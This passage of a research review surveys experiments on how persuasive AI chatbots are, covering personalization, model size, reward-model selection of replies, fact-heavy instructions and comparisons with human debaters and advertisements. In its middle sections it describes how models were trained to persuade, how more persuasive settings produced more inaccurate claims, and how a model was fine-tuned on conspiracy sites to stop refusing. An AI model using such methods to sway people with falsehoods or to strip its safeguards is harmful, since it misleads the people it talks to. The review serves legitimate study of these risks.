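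Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things rather than prefer the familiar. They scored political advertisements from Facebook on their expected appeal to open people, then measured the gap between each advertisement's score and the participant's own openness score. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, persuasiveness ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a 1-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of mismatch.

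Simchon and colleagues then had language models rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. The effect was 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. They argue that such small effects can matter at scale. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, "persuaded" here means rating an advertisement above the midpoint for persuasiveness, not changing one's mind about the policy or party it promotes.

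In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations by having each participant read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and humans wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person.

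In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. Correct tailoring therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic text in the second experiment.

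Caffier and colleagues reused the same AI posts in the second experiment, so it doesn't show that the AI had become better at tailoring. They changed only the human writers, from academically trained ones to members of the public who wrote for people like themselves. The benefit could have come mainly from those new human posts, or from chance differences between the two samples. All six charities competed for the same 10 cents, so the results show which posts attracted a larger share, not whether tailoring makes people more generous overall.

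### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare personalized messages with different things. Simchon and colleagues compare better matches with worse ones, and Matz and colleagues compare a politician whose message fits the participant's ideology with one whose message doesn't. Neither comparison shows whether a matched message beats a good generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, correctly targeted messages did 1.7 points better than falsely targeted ones and 1.4 points worse than generic ones, so personalization could look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison, though neither difference is statistically clear.

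For a campaign, the relevant comparison is usually between a personalized message and a generic one, because it has little reason to send people arguments designed for somebody else. It may still do so by mistake, since commercial data about people is often wrong, and a message personalized on wrong information can be less persuasive than a generic one.

Studies also differ in whether they measure persuasion or ask people how persuasive a message seems. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained. People may rate a message highly because it sounds like something they would write, without changing their minds. Ratings can also miss differences in behaviour. In the second donation experiment, people gave the AI's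 generic and correctly tailored posts almost identical ratings (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7), even though tailored posts in general, including those by humans, raised more money.

The models may also have had too little information about each person. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticized Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment on these grounds, arguing that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for rich psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. They agree that their experiment doesn't rule out benefits from better data or other methods.

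The criticism applies less to Hackenburg and colleagues, whose models were given people's own written explanations as well as demographic facts and still gained less than a point. But a short explanation covers only part of what someone thinks. A model told that a person is a 50-year-old Conservative may also write for a stereotype, which Hackenburg and Margetts suggest is one reason their targeted messages did no better.

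The simplest explanation for the small gains is that generic arguments are already strong. If most people find the same few points convincing, a model can use those points without knowing who is reading. In conversation it can also ask questions and respond to objections, so it can learn much of what a profile would have provided. This would explain why the advantage is so small in the large chat experiments. It doesn't explain the debate result as well, but the corrected estimate is too uncertain to need a separate explanation.

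### Signals people don't choose to share

Some personal information wouldn't come out in conversation, however long it lasted. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot people's heart rate and pupil size, measured by a virtual reality headset, while it argued against their opinions. Twenty-four people each had four conversations, two with the data and two without. They learned about the monitoring only halfway through.

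While the monitoring was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all the conversations, people moved an average of 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the data (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

These differences are large, but 24 people recruited through a university are too few to give a reliable estimate. The chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. A more assertive style might have been more persuasive even if the chatbot misread people's reactions. A better test would give some chatbots the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil data.

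### What a long acquaintance might add

None of these experiments has tested an AI that has months of private history with one person. Someone who uses an assistant every day may tell it about their marriage, debts, health and grudges. Those conversations could also show which arguments they have rejected, whom they trust and when they tend to be upset. In the experiments, a model typically has some demographic facts, a trait score or a few sentences of explanation, and one brief exchange in which to use them. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at working out what would persuade a particular person.

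The experiments also test only how much more persuasive an argument becomes when its wording draws on personal information. Someone trying to cause a rare, serious outcome could use the same information to decide whom to approach, when, and about what. Information that barely helps to persuade a random person about energy policy might still help identify the one person in ten thousand who is ready to act on a grievance.

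The small average gain of 0.43 points could come entirely from one person in a hundred moving an extra 43 points, so we can't tell from the average whether personalization has rare, very large effects. An experiment could test this by recruiting people who already use an assistant with a long memory and, with their consent, randomly assigning whether it can use that memory while trying to persuade them. It would need thousands of participants to compare the largest changes as well as the averages.

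## Do larger or specially trained models persuade more?

Larger language models persuade somewhat more than smaller ones, but training and instructions can matter more than size. All three have had larger effects than personalization. The relative importance of the three affects who could run a persuasion campaign, because only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, whereas many people could retrain or instruct an existing one.

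### Size and single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how model size affects persuasion, using single messages instead of conversations. They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words about ten US policy issues, three per model on each issue. They then randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing.

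The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The largest were the commercial systems GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, but the researchers assumed they had 300 billion parameters. The researchers gave the open models (those anyone can download and modify) the same extra training in following instructions, which made it easier to isolate the effect of size.

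A message from a model of average size moved people 5.8 points toward its position. Doubling a model's size added about 0.9 of a point, whether from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion, so each additional point took far more parameters than the one before. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not detectably less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

Returns may shrink even faster than this. The best-fitting curve that Hackenburg and colleagues tested levels off. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, whereas a constant gain per doubling would make the difference about 5.8 points. But the levelling curve fit only modestly better, with an average error of 1.40 versus 1.47 when predicting models left out of the fit, so the evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence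 for diminishing returns.

One possible reason for a ceiling is that the smaller models often failed at the basic task. The researchers scored messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect, and size no longer predicted persuasiveness after the researchers adjusted for this score. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict it either. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they couldn't improve on this measure. The analysis was exploratory and can't establish that competence caused the larger models' advantage.

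Persuasiveness also varied more across individual messages than across models, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.0 points after accounting for model size. Some of the variation across messages probably comes from failed messages by weak models, but it suggests that picking the best of many messages could increase persuasion more than switching to a larger model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling for ordinary models at about 12 points in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, an earlier version of the study, and warned that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

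### Size in conversation

A model's abilities have more chance to matter in a conversation, because the model has to keep track of the exchange and answer objections. In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. They measured scale by compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, had about 64,000 times the estimated compute of the smallest.

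Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the average effect, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation. Among models that companies had trained in their own undisclosed ways, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That gain was detectably smaller than the one among the open models, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that additional compute had no effect.

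Larger commercial models weren't consistently more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which had roughly 5 times its estimated compute, and 9.1 for Grok-3, which had roughly 12 times. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size as the newer one, moved people 8.6 points. A direct comparison put the gap between the two versions at 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point difference between these separate estimates.

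To compare that gap with the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues extended the overall trend beyond the largest models of the time, which moved people about 10.6 points. The predicted gain for a model with *k* times as much compute is 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points.

| Change | Gain in average effect | Resulting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute | 1.6 points (predicted) | 12.2 points |
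| 100 times the compute | 3.2 points (predicted) | 13.8 points |
| August 2024 to March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 3.5 points (observed) | 11.8 points |

On this trend, gaining 3.5 points through compute alone would take about 160 times as much compute, or anywhere from 44 to about 1,900 times as much using the ends of the interval around 1.59. A change in training may well increase persuasion more than a hundredfold increase in compute would, but the range is too wide to be sure. We also can't tell from the data what OpenAI changed between the versions, or whether anyone there meant to make the model more persuasive.

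### How to train a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion deliberately. Their most successful method had four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, along with the person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which reads a conversation up to some point and predicts how far the person's belief will change.
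3. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later experiment.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This procedure leaves the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. It relies on a model's ability to answer the same remark in many ways, some more persuasive than others.

The reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 points across two open models from Meta, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

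Commercial models gained much less, an average of 0.63 points on top of 9.8. They had no detectable gain in one experiment and gained 0.8 points in the next. The researchers suggest this is because commercial models' candidate replies are more alike, which gives the reward model less to choose from. They also think the method could be improved, because theirs chose only among replies written under the same instructions. A system that could switch between a factual reply and a story, for example, would have more variety.

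The researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points could easily have been chance. A plausible explanation is that many of these conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, in which case copying the chatbot's replies would not help with other people. The reward model also learned from conversations that failed, so it had a better chance of separating the effect of the replies from the person's receptiveness.

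A later experiment provides weak evidence against this result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments. The second stage increased the average attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, which trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing.

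Dalmiere and colleagues compared the persuasion-trained model with one last trained on conspiracy websites, so the improvement may only reflect more sensible arguments. They also found that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did, which conflicts with most other research. But in their supplementary analysis, GPT-4's texts were much more persuasive than neutral ones for people with typical initial views, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. They did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand.

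### More facts, and more false ones

Instructions also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. With the simplest, which only told it to be as persuasive as possible, the average effect was 8.3 points. Instructions to present a lot of facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Two approaches did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the person's views, much as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did. The researchers note that such techniques may work less well when an AI uses them.

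Hackenburg and colleagues propose that these differences largely reflect information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from the conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages concern differences between the conditions' average effects, so they don't explain why one person's views shifted much more than another's in the same condition.

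Because the researchers randomized the instructions, the extra persuasion must come from something the instructions changed. That could be the number of claims, but a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more authoritative or write longer replies. The reward model's results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model's choices must have improved the replies in other ways too, perhaps by favouring more relevant claims.

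The extra claims were less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to nearly ten. The March 2025 version was also less accurate than the August 2024 version, by 12.5 percentage points, and the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

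The falsehoods don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade more. A simpler explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs short of true ones that help its case. But the test of deliberate deception increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it can't rule out that a well-chosen lie would be very persuasive to a particular person.

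Imitation training, by contrast, made the Llama models' claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models detectably more persuasive. The methods that most increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy, but further training does not always do so.

### Instructions that work for one model and not another

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same information instructions with newer models and found no overall benefit. Its two experiments, run in August and November 2025, included 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 and whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The results below show how much the chatbots increased the percentage of people taking their side, compared with a control group.

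| Model | Simple instructions | Instructions to use information |
|---|---|---|
| *August experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The clearest pattern is that instructions to use information made OpenAI's models less persuasive. In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model under simple instructions and the least persuasive under instructions to use information. Claude's and Grok's gains in persuasiveness are less certain, because they were larger in November but under one percentage point in August, well within what chance could produce.

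Chen and colleagues suspect that their results differ from earlier ones mainly because they tested different models. The choice of issues may matter too. Many Americans have heard the main arguments about the minimum wage, so another statistic may add little. The issues Hackenburg and colleagues tested were often less familiar, so a chatbot could more easily tell people something new.

To look for other explanations, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes in opinion. Urging the person to do something, such as signing a petition, was most strongly associated with larger changes, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under simple instructions. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree, so the suggestion may be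 a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Similarly, rebutting the person was associated with smaller changes, perhaps because people who resist receive more rebuttals.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments provide only limited support for this because the designs differed. In August the chatbots argued the same side to everyone, while in November they always argued against the person's initial view. Both experiments included Grok 4, so the other models can be roughly compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes favour the newer models, but each is uncertain by several points.

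### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, instructions, training and personalization. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would be most persuasive. To avoid selecting conversations for lucky results, they made each prediction without using that conversation's own outcome. They then compared the actual outcomes of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions to those of the control group.

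| | All conversations | 500 with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Average effect, initial opponents | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures come from the version accepted by *Science*. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 26.5 points for initial opponents and 29.7% for inaccurate claims.

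An effect of 26.1 points would move someone who began at 30 on the agreement scale to 56, from clear disagreement to mild agreement. These conversations exceeded the overall average by 6.5 points. At 0.30 points per claim, their 16.9 additional claims would account for about 5.1 of those points, which fits the information-density explanation. However, newer evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that the same method could fail with a different model.

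The estimate covers only single short conversations and combinations that the researchers had tested by May 2025, so it isn't an upper limit on AI persuasion. A reward model trained on newer models' conversations might do better.

### More persuaders, and a higher average

Strong persuasion is already available to people with few resources. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that small groups could train one to promote extreme ideologies without interference from a company's safeguards. However, their own small model relied on a specially trained copy of GPT-4o to choose its replies. To avoid relying on OpenAI, someone would need another capable model to choose the replies and tens of thousands of conversations to train it on.

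Someone using AI for ordinary political persuasion might not need to train a model. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the commercial chatbots almost never refused to argue for their assigned side. Claude declined in one conversation and discussed both sides instead. Companies' safeguards would presumably be stricter if someone asked for help recruiting people to violence.

These gains are all in the average effect, but they could also make very large individual changes more common. Suppose individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure invented for illustration. With an average of 9.4, about 6 people in 1,000 would move more than 60 points. Raising the average to 15.9 with the same spread would increase that to about 14 in 1,000. But if large changes happen only to a few unusually susceptible people, an improvement that works by giving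 everyone more facts might barely affect them.

No condition in these experiments came close to persuading everyone. Even GPT-5's best result corresponds to about one person in five switching sides, on net. The experiments also show no sign of a threshold in model size or training beyond which persuasion becomes nearly certain, although they can't rule one out for future models.

The persuasion training also didn't aim at rare, very large effects. The reward model learned to predict belief change in general, so it would tend to favour replies that usually work over those that usually fail but occasionally change someone's views drastically. A developer could try to train a reward model on only the largest changes, but examples would be scarce. If one conversation in 10,000 overturned someone's beliefs, the 56,283 training conversations would contain about six.

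## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people and campaign advertisements?

In recent experiments, AI models have changed opinions more than skilled human persuaders did in the same kind of text conversation, and more than a campaign advertisement did. Earlier research had suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI-written and human-written persuasion. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

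A chatbot that is only as persuasive as an ordinary volunteer matters mainly because it can hold more conversations. If it also outperforms the best people a campaign could hire, each conversation is more persuasive than almost any a voter could have had before.

### Persuaders with money at stake

A tie between AI and human persuaders means little if the humans had no reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore offered money to both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. (An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger first.) In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the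 AI company Anthropic, or a person who earned money by talking them into a particular answer. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Both figures include answers that people would have chosen anyway, so it is better to compare accuracy with that of people who worked alone, who got 70.2% of questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised and lowered it by 7.8 points in the same two cases.

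Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each quiz question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude to wrong answers. People followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders had no such drop. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an AI's lead in one conversation may not carry over to a long series of them, at least when people can catch it being wrong.

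The advantage also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it was better at misleading people.

### Champions and professionals

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues and used the same 0 to 100 agreement scale as their earlier study. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

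The AI persuaders were more persuasive than every group of people tested. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on information.

| Human persuaders | Experience | AI's lead (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Competed at world championships | 4.6 |
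| 43 coached debaters | Trained with a tool built around the AI | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters each held about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. It is hard to say how much this helped, because estimates of how far the uncoached debaters trailed the AI vary. The gap is 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another that compares them only with AI conversations from their own experiment. Coaching may therefore have narrowed the gap by anything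 from half a point to two points.

The canvassers moved people 6.9 points relative to the control group, probably less than the debaters did. Canvassers usually work face to face, so much of their skill may not help in a chat window. In 71% of the human conversations in the first two experiments, persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points. So the humans didn't lose simply because they chose to rely on facts. Kalla and Broockman had found that stories and listening made a difference, but their canvassers spoke to voters aloud and tried to reduce hostility toward a group of people.

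Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. AI therefore got more people to change sides, but these percentages don't measure how far anyone moved, so they aren't evidence that it produced more drastic conversions.

### Why the AI won

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the uncoached debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI systems to human speed and length. The models didn't follow length instructions precisely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'. These AI systems averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds between messages.

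Under these limits, the AI's lead over coached debate champions disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which fits the earlier evidence on information density. They also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them by about 7. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the test doesn't show which one mattered more.

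Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation after finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage in the quiz was partly associated with its heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Sounding certain may have helped that model, but it can't explain why later models beat the debaters. In the newer experiments, the AI systems used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce their lead.

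The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste text, because the researchers wanted to keep them from using AI, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff who text voters can send prewritten paragraphs, which might close part of the gap. But they would still have to choose and adapt those paragraphs, which the AI can do almost instantly.

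If AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, whether this advantage makes very large effects on individuals more likely depends on why extra claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that a long list might make the case look strong, or that more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument a person is most receptive to. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The first two would probably spread the extra effect across many people, while the third could produce a large change in someone whom a shorter conversation wouldn't have persuaded.

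### Could an exceptional person still win?

An AI that persuades better than the average debater could still be less persuasive than a few exceptional people. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such people by estimating each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates, including separate ones for people who took part both before and after coaching. None exceeded the AI's average effect of 13.9 points. Their statistical model predicted that a new human persuader would exceed that average less than 0.1% of the time.

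The prediction is so low because persuaders within each group seemed to differ very little. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation between them was about 0.7 points. Coached debaters trailed the AI by 4.1 points on average, so a debater would have to be almost six standard deviations better than the group's average to match it, which is practically impossible if skill follows a bell curve.

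The bell curve is an assumption, and it matters most for the most persuasive people. The uncoached debaters held only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure any one person's skill precisely. A sample of a few hundred people also can't show whether one person in 100,000 is more persuasive than the curve predicts. The experiments are strong evidence that AI is better than almost anyone a campaign could hire at persuading strangers by text, but much weaker evidence about the most persuasive people alive.

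Even if a few such people exist, they can't talk to everyone. A million 14-minute conversations would take one person about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work. An AI can hold all of those conversations at once with the same level of skill.

If AI made highly skilled persuaders widely available, rare, very large effects could become more common even if the best persuaders became no better. As an invented example, suppose one listener in 10,000 would change their beliefs drastically, but only after talking to a highly skilled persuader, and one conversation in 100 involves such a persuader. Drastic changes would then happen in one conversation per million. If every conversation involved such a persuader, they would happen in one per 10,000, a hundred times as often. This calculation assumes that the skill needed to shift opinions on British policy is also the skill needed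 to overturn someone's beliefs, which the experiments didn't test.

### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations, which is useful because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

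| | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers' effect. This ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, but the AI's lead of 14.7p is well established. Much of that lead came from larger gifts, with donors giving an average of 12.9p more with the AI than with the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was also 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI.

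People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy and on how much they enjoyed the conversation. This is evidence against the idea that people gave in to an unpleasant barrage of facts. It doesn't establish that the AI's warmth raised money, because people may have given generous ratings to whoever convinced them.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the study overstates the donation result because the amounts were so small. The firm's records support that concern, since its real campaigns raised about £36.50 per donor, more than 36 times the maximum donation in the experiment. People were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier than paying from a bank account. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends to a real but minor act. It provides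 little evidence about acts that are dangerous or require a large sacrifice, which matter more for rare, very large consequences.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, so these are a more realistic comparison for AI than a champion debater. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares chatbots with advertisements directly. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues showed 954 people a 43-second video in favour of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points relative to the control group. The chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, and the weakest of the four models, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

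The researchers had also planned to compare the chatbots with a video advertisement about the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Instead, they used the effect of a similar advertisement from their own earlier research. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. This evidence is weaker because it compares people from different experiments, but the chatbots' effect was larger with or without the adjustment.

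The earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no such lead. Chen and colleagues first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. A second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot and the advertisements did equally well on the yes-or-no measure, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full scale.

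Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models. That may be right, but they also changed the chatbots' instructions. The earlier instructions drew on canvasser training and emphasized listening, rapport and vulnerability, and the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In the newer experiment, the instructions either left the method open or told the chatbots to provide information, and the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. Some of the apparent progress could come from longer messages, since limiting the length and speed of AI messages erased the AI's lead over debaters.

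The comparison with advertisements is also per person and doesn't adjust for time spent. The video took 43 seconds, while people could spend up to 500 seconds with a chatbot, so the video had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect on views about immigration in probably a small fraction of the time. The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

### What the human persuaders had to do without

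All the human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and the live ones could communicate only by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in spoken or face-to-face conversation, or with someone who already trusts them. They cite research in which video persuaded only slightly better than text, and in which skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, so seeing and hearing the persuader may matter less than one would expect. Relationships may matter more, since messages between friends can be unusually effective.

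Linch accepts that AI beats experts in the laboratory but places its overall persuasive ability somewhere between the median person's and the median professional's. This is partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, influencing large audiences and inventing ideologies, while the experiments test one short conversation. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have affected the world. That is reasonable evidence about AI's influence so far but weaker evidence about its ability, because even a very persuasive chatbot has no influence on people who never talk to it.

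The human persuaders in these experiments had no relationship with participants or authority over them, which matters especially for the rare cases where persuasion has very large consequences. A minister considering a decision hears from advisers, colleagues and old friends, whose opinions carry weight because of who they are and what they could do in response. Beating an anonymous debater by 4 points doesn't show that an AI could outweigh any of them. But the AI systems had no relationship with participants either, and an assistant that someone has long trusted might carry more weight.

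## What do the conspiracy-belief experiments show about large changes of mind?

Conversations with an AI have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth on average, and roughly a quarter of believers ended up doubting a theory they had endorsed minutes earlier. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) explains that these beliefs were conventionally thought to meet deep psychological needs and so to be almost impossible to change with evidence. The experiments are unusually informative about large individual changes because the AI argued against each person's own reasons, and some of the researchers reported how many people's beliefs changed by a large amount as well as the average change.

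### Arguing with believers

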